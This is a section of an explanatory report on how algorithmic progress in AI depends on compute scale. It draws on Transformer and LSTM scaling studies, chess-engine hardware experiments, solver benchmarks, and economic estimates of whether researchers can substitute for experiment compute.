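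The fitted slope was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times more compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times more for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at the easy target used in the ablations and 29-fold at a harder one. At the compute of notable models in 2017, the extrapolated advantage was about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed to the Transformer.

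The retro Transformer's slope was 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's. If that small difference is real, the gain from the later changes would nearly double as compute grows by six orders of magnitude, but this effect is minor compared with the gap between either Transformer and the LSTM.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided their compute. Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade off a larger network against more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger network, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained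 to test it. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on small models and did not count all of their parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice, but did not measure it in training runs. They assumed that DeepMind's equation for loss was correct. By their formulas, a developer with 10²² FLOP who followed Kaplan would train a network of about 41 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of text. The best use of the same compute is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. A developer who balanced the two correctly could match the Kaplan-style network with about 3.4 times less compute.

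The two recommendations nearly agree at the scales Kaplan's team studied but diverge at larger scales. The same formulas give a saving of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022 and DeepMind's afterward, but for many models it is unclear which rule the developer used.

### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues then combined these gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

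| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The figure for other changes includes an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their parts on each token. The total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokens, many small innovations that the team did not test, or errors in the slopes could explain the gap.

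For a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations would have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Most of the reconstructed gain, a factor of nearly 170, therefore appeared only because training runs grew.

### Progress relative to what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older algorithm used for comparison, called the reference algorithm. Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using about four times more compute each time and changing nothing else. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions, such a model is always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which runs all its parts on every token. Measured against dense Transformers, the gain is twofold every year, so the measured rate of progress is 0% a year.

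The same models improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. An LSTM developer would have to increase compute almost sevenfold each year to match the laboratory's fourfold increases. After five years, the gain over LSTMs would be more than 11 times its starting value, even without any new discoveries.

The 63% correctly describes how quickly LSTMs would fall behind, but a laboratory that already uses Transformers can't use that gain to make up for a shortage of chips. If its compute stops growing, its advantage over LSTMs stops growing too. To do better with the same compute, it needs a better algorithm than the one it already has.

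Therefore, even if algorithmic efficiency has grown exponentially relative to an old model, that trend may be a poor guide to how much researchers will improve on current models. A related problem is the tenfold difference Erdil and Besiroglu found between easy and hard targets in image recognition. In both cases, the measured gain is largest where the old algorithm performs worst.

### Which innovations depend on compute

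The University of Chicago team mentioned earlier had already proposed that the Transformer was a scale-dependent improvement. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it does little or even harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute.

They estimated from published results that the Transformer reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50. For example, the best earlier system for translating English into French had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. They estimated a factor of 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts networks and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent, and estimated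 a factor of less than 2 for each of the compute-independent innovations.

The team then tested five of the smaller innovations on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Innovation | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
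| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Layer normalisation keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, and rotary encoding tracks the order of tokens. FlashAttention performs the same calculation but moves less data inside the chip, so it saved time (about a third at the larger size) but almost no FLOP. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when people use the finished model.

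The two compute-dependent innovations improved with scale, as the team had predicted, but neither beat the baseline at either size. The experiment therefore shows only that they became less harmful, and all the evidence for large gains from such innovations comes from other researchers. The combined benefit of the compute-independent innovations fell by almost half when the network roughly doubled in size, so their gains were not constant across scales. The team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, whereas a full-size run takes about 600,000.

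The reported gain for sparse attention at the larger size looks wrong. It is given as 0.96, but sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so by the paper's own definition the gain should be above 1. Correcting this would strengthen the case that sparse attention is compute-dependent, but the discrepancy also shows that such small differences are weak evidence. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent innovations had supplied perhaps 99% of all past gains, but the experiments do not support a figure that precise.

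Sanderson and colleagues attribute the Transformer's advantage to its ability to process all tokens in parallel, which keeps large numbers of chips busy. That may be why developers could build such large Transformers, but it can't explain the difference in slope that Gundlach and colleagues found, because parallel processing saves time without changing the number of operations. Kaplan's team had suggested that the advantage comes from making better use of long passages, which would reduce the compute needed as well as the time.

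### How far to trust the extrapolation

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the total efficiency gain at a scale about five orders of magnitude above its largest runs, which used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. For example, the Transformer's scaling line could stop being steeper than the LSTM's somewhere beyond 10¹⁷ FLOP.

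Even if the lines stay straight, small errors in their slopes can change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Across that range, scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain, measured in logarithms. The total also differs between versions of the paper, and the 6,930 in the abstract listed by the 2026 ICML conference is about twice the latest figure. The conclusion that gains grew with scale is therefore much more reliable than any particular estimate of their size.

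The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and there is very little research on scaling LSTMs. To make the test fairer, Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates at many sizes, found that one layer worked better than two, and removed a standard safeguard against memorising the training data because the LSTM did better without it. But they acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings at every size might narrow the gap or change the slope. They give the example of the optimiser SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for Transformers, until Srećković and colleagues nearly closed the gap in 2025 with the right settings.

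The training passages were also only 128 tokens long. If Transformers owe their advantage to long passages, this would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

The gap is not inherent to networks that carry a memory forward through the text. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a redesigned LSTM, called xLSTM, with a Transformer of the type used in Llama 2. Across 672 models trained with between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, xLSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget. Its memory step takes less compute than attention on long passages, so the same budget can train a larger network.

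This result suggests that the Transformer was one of several possible routes to a steeper curve. If nobody had invented it, researchers might eventually have gotten much of the same gain from a better LSTM. The result does not mean that Gundlach's team tuned the old LSTM badly, because xLSTM is a new design that borrows its overall structure from the Transformer.

### Tests at larger scale

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) also tested whether a change in design can alter the slope, using far more compute than Gundlach's team had. They began training with a shallow Transformer and added layers partway through, reasoning that networks learn simple patterns first, so extra depth is more useful later. They worked out the best settings separately for each design, which guards against the tuning problem.

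At 10²⁰ FLOP, the growing network matched a standard Transformer with 1.55 times less compute. Chen and colleagues then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter version with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times more than any run they had used to fit their scaling curve. Its loss matched the curve's prediction, and the reduction in compute grew to about 1.8 times. They project a reduction of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. The model also used about 20 times less compute than a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to match it on a set of benchmarks, but that difference includes the effect of six years of other improvements.

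This is good evidence that scale-dependent innovations exist at thousands of times the compute Gundlach's team used, and that researchers can predict their gains over at least a modest range. But each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain from growing the network by only about 12%, whereas it multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 2.4, based on the slopes fitted to the LSTM and the Transformer. Other scale-dependent innovations may well be closer to network growth than to the Transformer.

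There is less evidence that smaller improvements depend on scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a follow-up from Gundlach's group, analyses a public competition to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The winning entries imply that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The improvements helped networks of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters about equally, with slightly larger gains on the smaller ones. Some of the improvements probably help only at one particular size.

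The competition also suggests that the original accounting was incomplete. For 2019 to 2023, the group's earlier experiments predict a gain of 2.85, while the competition implies 6.77. Contestants may have tailored their methods to the test, but according to the follow-up, the paper probably left out some innovations. If the missing innovations work equally well at all scales, the 88% figure overstates the contribution of scale-dependent changes.

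Mixture-of-experts networks could push the share the other way. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 because these networks are hard to test at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of about 7 at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates about 20 at only 10²⁰. The two estimates differ widely, but both exceed 2. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* derives gains of 3 to 6 from another paper, depending on how small a fraction of the network runs on each token. The commenter adds that many comparisons underestimate the gain because a mixture-of-experts network needs more training text per active parameter than a dense one to perform at its best.

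### Data and post-training

Most of these comparisons measure how well a model predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues held the training data constant and covered innovations only through 2023, so their total leaves out most of the progress in data and post-training described in the previous section.

The two scale-dependent changes cannot explain that later progress. Switching to a steeper curve lowers the compute needed for a fixed target only once. Scher's catch-up rate of 16-fold a year is based on models released between 2023 and 2025, when Transformers were already standard and DeepMind had published its correction. Better data, post-training and distillation are more likely causes. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho makes a similar point about the preceding year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

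It is not yet known whether those newer gains depend on scale. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, probably do. A model learns this way by repeating what worked, so it has to solve some of the problems before it can improve, and small models may solve too few. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level. But no one has measured the gain at different amounts of compute, as has been done for text prediction.

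Some data improvements may instead help more at small scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering out poor text helped small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones, for which keeping all the text worked best. A developer with few chips would then gain more from filtering than a developer with many. If much of the recent progress comes from improvements like this, smaller developers could use better data in place of compute, which the Transformer did not let them do.

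### What follows if compute stops growing

Forethought used the November 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare progress at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP with progress along the historical path of growing compute. At constant compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from the Transformer, so the doubling time would be much longer without it.

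Scale dependence suggests that future progress at constant compute will also be slower than the usual estimates imply, which would make caps on training compute more effective. Forethought considers this a reasonable reading, but argues that scale dependence also makes past progress a worse guide to the future. If each level of compute makes different innovations worthwhile, researchers working with 10²⁷ FLOP may find more or better ones than researchers working with 10¹⁸ did. Future progress at constant compute could therefore be slower or faster than the usual estimates imply.

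The first reading has more support for now because it is based on measurements, while the second depends on what researchers might find at scales they have barely explored. But Gundlach's team identified only two large scale-dependent changes in eleven years, too few to estimate how often to expect more.

Growing compute may also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. With the compute available then, a good Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000 and a badly built one by perhaps 100, so researchers could hardly miss the advantage. With only 10¹⁵ FLOP, the advantage would be less than tenfold, and a well-tuned LSTM or a mistake in the Transformer could hide it. To that extent, more compute can make up for weaker judgment about which ideas to pursue.

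## What old and new game engines show

Researchers can test more directly in chess than in most fields how compute and algorithms combine, because many old chess programs still run. They can run a 1990s program on a modern computer, or slow a modern program to the speed of a 1990s computer, and count the wins.

A chess program, or engine, looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. Programmers call these positions nodes, and the number an engine examines per move is a rough measure of its compute. This is inference compute rather than training compute, because the engine uses it while playing. Better software examines fewer positions that follow from bad moves or scores positions more accurately.

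### Elo ratings and the two-by-two test

The Elo system rates players by their results against each other. A player rated x points above an opponent should average

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. On the human scale, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a grandmaster needs a rating of 2500, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014.

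The full experiment has four cells, with old and new software each run on old and new hardware. The interaction term is the number of points new software gains from the faster computer minus the number old software gains. If the interaction is zero, the contributions of hardware and software add up. If it is positive, the two are complementary in the sense that each adds more points when the other is present. This is a weaker condition than an elasticity of substitution below 1, and even the product A × C meets it.

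### A modern engine on a slow computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading open-source engine, and slower copies of itself, with some older engines for calibration. At full speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions. With the compute of a good 1997 home computer, it still rated about 3,000. In 1997, Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 running on a 486 processor from 1994 would have matched Kasparov.

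A year later, Hippke moved that date to 1997 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The original estimate relied on general measures of processor speed, while the new one used Stockfish's own speed on old machines. The change lowers the engine's rating on a 1997 computer to roughly 2,850. Home computers running the software of their day did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the better software was still worth around ten years of progress.

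Both estimates have errors that could make them too high or too low. Hippke left the slowed engine with more memory than an old computer would have had, which helped it. But nobody had rewritten Stockfish to suit an old processor, and doing so might have made it several times faster.

The follow-up also shows sharply diminishing returns to compute. Stockfish 8 lost only 14 points when its budget was halved from 17.5 million nodes per move, but 335 when it was halved from 8,500. It lost 272 points over the first 64-fold cut and 1,127 over the next.

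### An old engine on a fast computer

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), also by Hippke, ran the opposite test with Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games of an overnight run against a recent version of Stockfish on the same computer. That result cannot be converted into a rating difference, because the rating formula gives an expected score of zero only when the gap is infinite.

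Hippke then rented a server and ran 1,911 more games between Rebel and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, putting it 941 ± 63 points behind. That implies a rating of about 2,689 on the modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium. By Hippke's count, Rebel gained only 274 points from 200 times more compute.

These results and the Stockfish 8 experiment roughly fill the four cells.

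| Engine | 1990s computer | Modern computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 3,000 | about 3,400 | about 400 |

The new software gained about 126 points more from the faster hardware than the old software did, which is the interaction between the two. The total improvement, from the old program on the old machine to the new program on the new one, is 985 points. If the hardware is upgraded first, it accounts for 274 points, or 28%. If the software is upgraded first, hardware accounts for 400, or 41%. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, gives hardware 34%. Using the revised rating of 2,850 for Stockfish on a 1997 computer would make the interaction larger.

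The ratings come from different lists and time limits, however. More seriously, matches between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate rating differences. Stockfish 13 is 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 ahead on a list that compares many different engines. If self-play inflated Stockfish 8's 400-point hardware gain by the same proportion, the true gain would be about 240 points, less than Rebel's. Hippke's calibration against other engines should have limited the inflation, but the chess table is still weak evidence for a positive interaction.

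Hippke's comparison covers a shorter period, from Stockfish 3 in 2013 to Stockfish 13 in 2021. Each engine ran at the speed of a good home processor from its year. The 2021 processor was eight times faster, and running Stockfish 3 at that speed raised its rating by 189 points. That is 50% of the 379-point gap on the independent list, or 30% of the self-play gap. To match Stockfish 13, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times more compute. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so each doubling added 63 points on average. At that rate, the five doublings in a 32-fold increase would add 315 points, not 379. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the gap in such short games may have been smaller than on the list.

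In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) tested a claim by two strong players that chess engines had improved only because computers had become faster. Komodo 8, then a new engine, ran on a smartphone and played Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, which ran on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few for a precise rating. One reader also thought the desktop was closer to ten times faster, though another measured a 41-fold difference with chess software. Even if the difference was only tenfold, the result is hard to reconcile with the players' claim.

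### How much progress was adaptation to bigger computers?

Hippke ran the old-engine tests in response to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment separating three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how much a huge increase in software research might achieve, and past gains from adapting to bigger computers would be a poor guide if computers stopped getting bigger.

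Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer of its time, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the old engine gets more compute until it catches up. If the new software is A times as efficient at every level of play, the old engine needs A times as much compute as the new one in both matches. If the new software is also better adapted to large computers, that factor is larger in the second match, where the engines play at the modern level.

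Stockfish 3 needed 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13, released eight years later, while Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about 27 times less. These factors are almost equal, which suggests that adaptation had little effect over this period, though Hippke estimated the second factor from only ten games.

Over longer periods, the factor seems to grow with the level of play. Christiano concluded from Hippke's graphs that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute. Stockfish 13 needs about 800 times less compute than Rebel to play at the higher level that Rebel reaches on a modern machine. Christiano's estimate used Stockfish 8, so some of the increase from 50 to 800 comes from newer software rather than the level of play.

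Nobody has given Rebel enough compute to match Stockfish 13 at full speed. Its 274-point gain from 200 times more compute is about 36 points per doubling. At that rate, closing the remaining 941 points would take another 26 doublings, or roughly 70 million times more compute, and the gain per doubling would probably shrink along the way. An engine that searched every line of play to its end would play perfectly, so some finite amount of compute would be enough in principle, but no computer could supply it.

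An experimenter can always measure how much less compute a new engine needs by slowing it down until it loses its advantage, but may be unable to measure how much more an old engine needs to match the new one. The share of progress credited to software therefore depends on the level of play chosen as the target. Christiano found that hardware mattered far more for reaching the 1995 level, because modern computers would have cut the cost over 1,000-fold and modern algorithms only about 50-fold. Software mattered far more for the 2015 level, because the old algorithms could hardly reach it at all. Hippke's estimate of the share due to algorithms also changes, from about half over ten years to 77% over 25 years.

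Around 1990, chess programming experts disagreed about how much hardware could improve an engine. Regan recounts that Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The team behind Deep Blue's predecessor projected that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3,400. Deep Blue's actual strength fell between the two predictions.

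### Draws and the ceiling on ratings

Extra compute gains a strong engine so few rating points partly because of draws. Regan argues that today's best engines could probably draw some games even against a perfect opponent. If an engine could draw 10% of those games, the perfect player would score at most 95%, which limits its rating lead over the engine to about 510 points. Near that ceiling, an engine can keep finding better moves without its rating rising much.

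This can hide complementarity between hardware and software. Suppose a new engine differs from the old one only in being 50 times as efficient at every scale. On any given computer, the new engine is further along the flattening curve, so switching to a faster computer adds fewer Elo points to it than to the old engine. The Elo interaction would then be negative even though the efficiency gain was constant.

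Chess may contain an example. In Hippke's follow-up, Stockfish 8's gain dropped below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million nodes per move. Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, stayed above that until about 4 million. The older engine got more points from extra compute, but that doesn't show its software was better suited to large computers. Christiano's method largely avoids this problem because it compares amounts of compute at equal strength.

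### The cost of training an engine

Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network called NNUE to judge positions. Its developers train the network in advance, so a count of the nodes examined during a game omits the training compute. Estimates based on distilled language models have the same problem.

Christiano wanted to use a version of Stockfish from before NNUE for this reason, but Hippke's main tests of old engines used Stockfish 13. Part of Stockfish 13's advantage over Stockfish 3 and Rebel therefore comes from training that may have been too expensive when the older programs came out. An earlier version would only partly solve the problem, because developers had already used massive automated testing to set the weights in hand-written evaluation formulas.

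Stored knowledge raises the same issue. Tables that store perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces occupy 140 terabytes and required enormous computation to produce. Hippke left them out of the old-engine tests and estimated they would add about 50 points.

The advantage of engines that rely on larger networks depends more on having a powerful computer. Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, can beat traditional engines on modern machines. But Hippke estimated that on a mid-1990s Pentium it would need about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. Some larger networks would not fit in an old computer's memory.

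### Go before and after neural networks

Before these experiments, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had estimated how much hardware and software contributed to progress in chess, Go and several other fields. Across these fields, algorithmic gains were roughly 50–100% as large as hardware gains. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year over three decades. In both games, hardware seemed to account for about half of the progress.

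Grace's usual method was to estimate how many points faster hardware should add, subtract them from the overall trend, and credit the rest to software. Grace did not run old and new programs on both old and new machines. In Go, each doubling of compute added around 100 points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Subtraction works only if the contributions of hardware and software are additive, so it can't measure any interaction between them.

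Chess rating lists show how easily gains from hardware and software can be confused. In 2008, the Swedish list moved to faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger version of the engine Rybka took the lead. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, describes the resulting jump as worth four years of normal progress. New hardware was only part of the reason, since lists that kept their hardware unchanged also recorded a large jump.

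*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) also covers chess and Go. According to MIT News, computing power explained 49–94% of the improvement in the five fields it covers. Even where that share is high, old software might not have improved as much with the same compute, because developers were also writing new software to exploit it.

In Go, neural networks soon made Grace's estimate a poor guide to the future. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that KataGo, a neural Go engine, reaches a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, while engines from before neural networks can't reach it even on large computing clusters. Measured by the compute used during play, that makes the software advantage enormous. The commenter still credits hardware, because nobody could have trained such networks on the computers of twenty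 years earlier.

### Other problems with old and new solvers

The clearest comparison of old and new software on old and new hardware comes from outside games. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. They ran three solvers dating from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on 200 problems, using computers from 1999 and 2019 and giving each solver 15 minutes per problem.

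| Solvers | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (1996–2003) | 26% | 40% | 14 points |
| New (2016–2019) | 47% | 96% | 49 points |

Faster hardware raised the new solvers' results by 35 percentage points more than the old solvers'. The new solvers also gained more proportionally, about 2-fold compared with 1.5-fold. On average, new software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. But the two combinations tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in each could handle.

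Solvers varied widely in how much they gained from the new computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, four more than Grasp despite 23 years of progress. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines.

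The size of the interaction also depends on the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues rejected one collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and avoided recent competition problems that were too large for the old computer. If many of the remaining problems were only slightly too hard for a new solver on a 1999 machine, even a modest speed-up would have greatly increased the number solved.

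Old solvers for mixed-integer linear programming also have difficulty catching up with newer ones. These programs find the best plan under a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster over the period and the algorithms about 50 times faster, which multiply to a total speedup of about 1,000 times. For linear programs without the whole-number requirement, the algorithms became about 9 times faster. But the researchers warn that these averages considerably understate algorithmic progress, because new solvers can finish many problems in seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

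Estimates for these solvers also differ widely. Hernandez and Brown found that solvers on fixed hardware had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, or nearly 700,000-fold in total. Even that figure may be too low, because time limits made the early solvers look faster than they were. The two studies used different problems and years, and progress was uneven. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes an almost tenfold speed-up from a single release, which added a technique called cutting planes and supporting features.

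### What carries over to trained models

The lesson from game engines that best applies to other AI systems is that the value of better software depends on the performance level and the amount of compute. For chess engines, as for Transformers and LSTMs, the newer method's compute advantage is much larger at a high performance target than at a low one, so no single percentage describes how much of the progress came from algorithms.

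The percentages probably don't transfer to neural networks. A chess engine with more time searches further and can in principle approach perfect play, while a trained model has limits set by its design and data that more compute alone may never overcome. Critics of Christiano's proposal also objected that chess is an unusual field, with a long history of small, steady improvements and few breakthroughs. Christiano replied that similar returns to research in several different fields would still be some evidence about neural networks. That seems fair, but it would require results from fields other than chess.

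Running a finished engine on an old computer also leaves out the compute needed to develop it. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which uses experiment compute. A good home processor from 2021 runs Stockfish 8 about 560 times faster than one from 1999, so an hour of testing on the newer machine would have taken more than three weeks on the older one. Stockfish could have played superb chess on a late-1990s computer, but programmers limited to such computers might have taken far longer to develop it.

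## Estimating whether researchers can replace experiment compute

No AI company has run the same research programme twice, once with many researchers and few chips and once with few researchers and many chips, so nobody knows how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists have instead tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from what AI companies buy, or have borrowed a figure from other industries. In the most detailed attempt for AI companies, the results are opposite depending on what counts as the compute input.

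### From purchases to an elasticity

Whitfill and Wu assume that a laboratory decides how much research effort it wants and then buys the cheapest mix of researchers and experiment compute that produces it. If a researcher costs w and a unit of compute costs r, then L researchers and K units of compute cost w × L + r × K.

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on researchers adds exactly as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the laboratory could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. With the CES function, this condition is

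(γ / (1 − γ)) × (K/L)^(−1/σ) = r/w

The left side is the value of one more unit of compute relative to one more researcher, and it falls as compute per researcher rises. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log(K/L) = σ × log(w/r) + σ × log(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so if we plot the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices, the points should lie along a line with slope σ.

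Whitfill and Wu then repeat the exercise with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. If T is the compute a laboratory uses for training, it can run

E = x × K/T

experiments, where x is 1 if only full-scale tests are informative and higher if smaller ones are good enough. Each experiment costs r × T/x, so experiments become more expensive whenever training runs grow faster than chips get cheaper. The same reasoning now leads to

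log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r) + (1 − σ) × log(T)

The value of x affects only the constant, as long as researchers don't get better over time at learning from small tests. If σ is 0, research compute per person rises in step with training compute, regardless of prices.

### Four companies, eleven years

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the dates they list account for only 25.

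Whitfill and Wu take headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They calculate each company's yearly training compute by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for the models it released that year, and reuse the previous year's figure if it released none. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used, divided by the operations the chips perform. Wages come from financial statements or, where there are none, from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

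Nobody publishes a yearly series for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call research compute their coarsest variable.

They also assume that AI systems contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, which they consider safe through 2023 and borderline for 2024. The regressions include a separate constant for each company, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the slope.

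### Why the two answers differ

With raw compute as the input, the estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

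A simplified example shows how one set of purchases can produce both numbers. Suppose wages and headcount stay the same, the price of a FLOP halves, and a laboratory's training runs grow sixfold. Its research compute, a fixed third of training compute, also grows sixfold. Measured in FLOP, compute per researcher rises sixfold as its price halves, which gives a σ of log 6 / log 2, or about 2.58.

The same purchases can also be measured in full-scale experiments. Each experiment now takes six times as many FLOP at half the price per FLOP, so it costs three times as much as before. The laboratory still runs as many experiments per researcher as it did before the price tripled, so it has apparently found no substitute for them, and σ is 0.

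Laboratories kept spending more on compute while each FLOP got cheaper. This may be because cheap compute was a good replacement for researchers, or because larger models required larger experiments.

Whitfill and Wu checked whether the results depended on particular years, companies or prices. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
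|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used in place of company wages | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version, but that isn't quite right for raw compute. The estimate from 2020 onward is less than one standard error above 1, the border between substitutes and complements. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell to 0.89, which makes the two inputs weak complements. With equal weights on compute and labour and a σ of 0.89, adding researchers could still raise research effort about 325-fold before reaching the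 ceiling, so in practice 0.89 differs little from 1, though it is far below 2.58.

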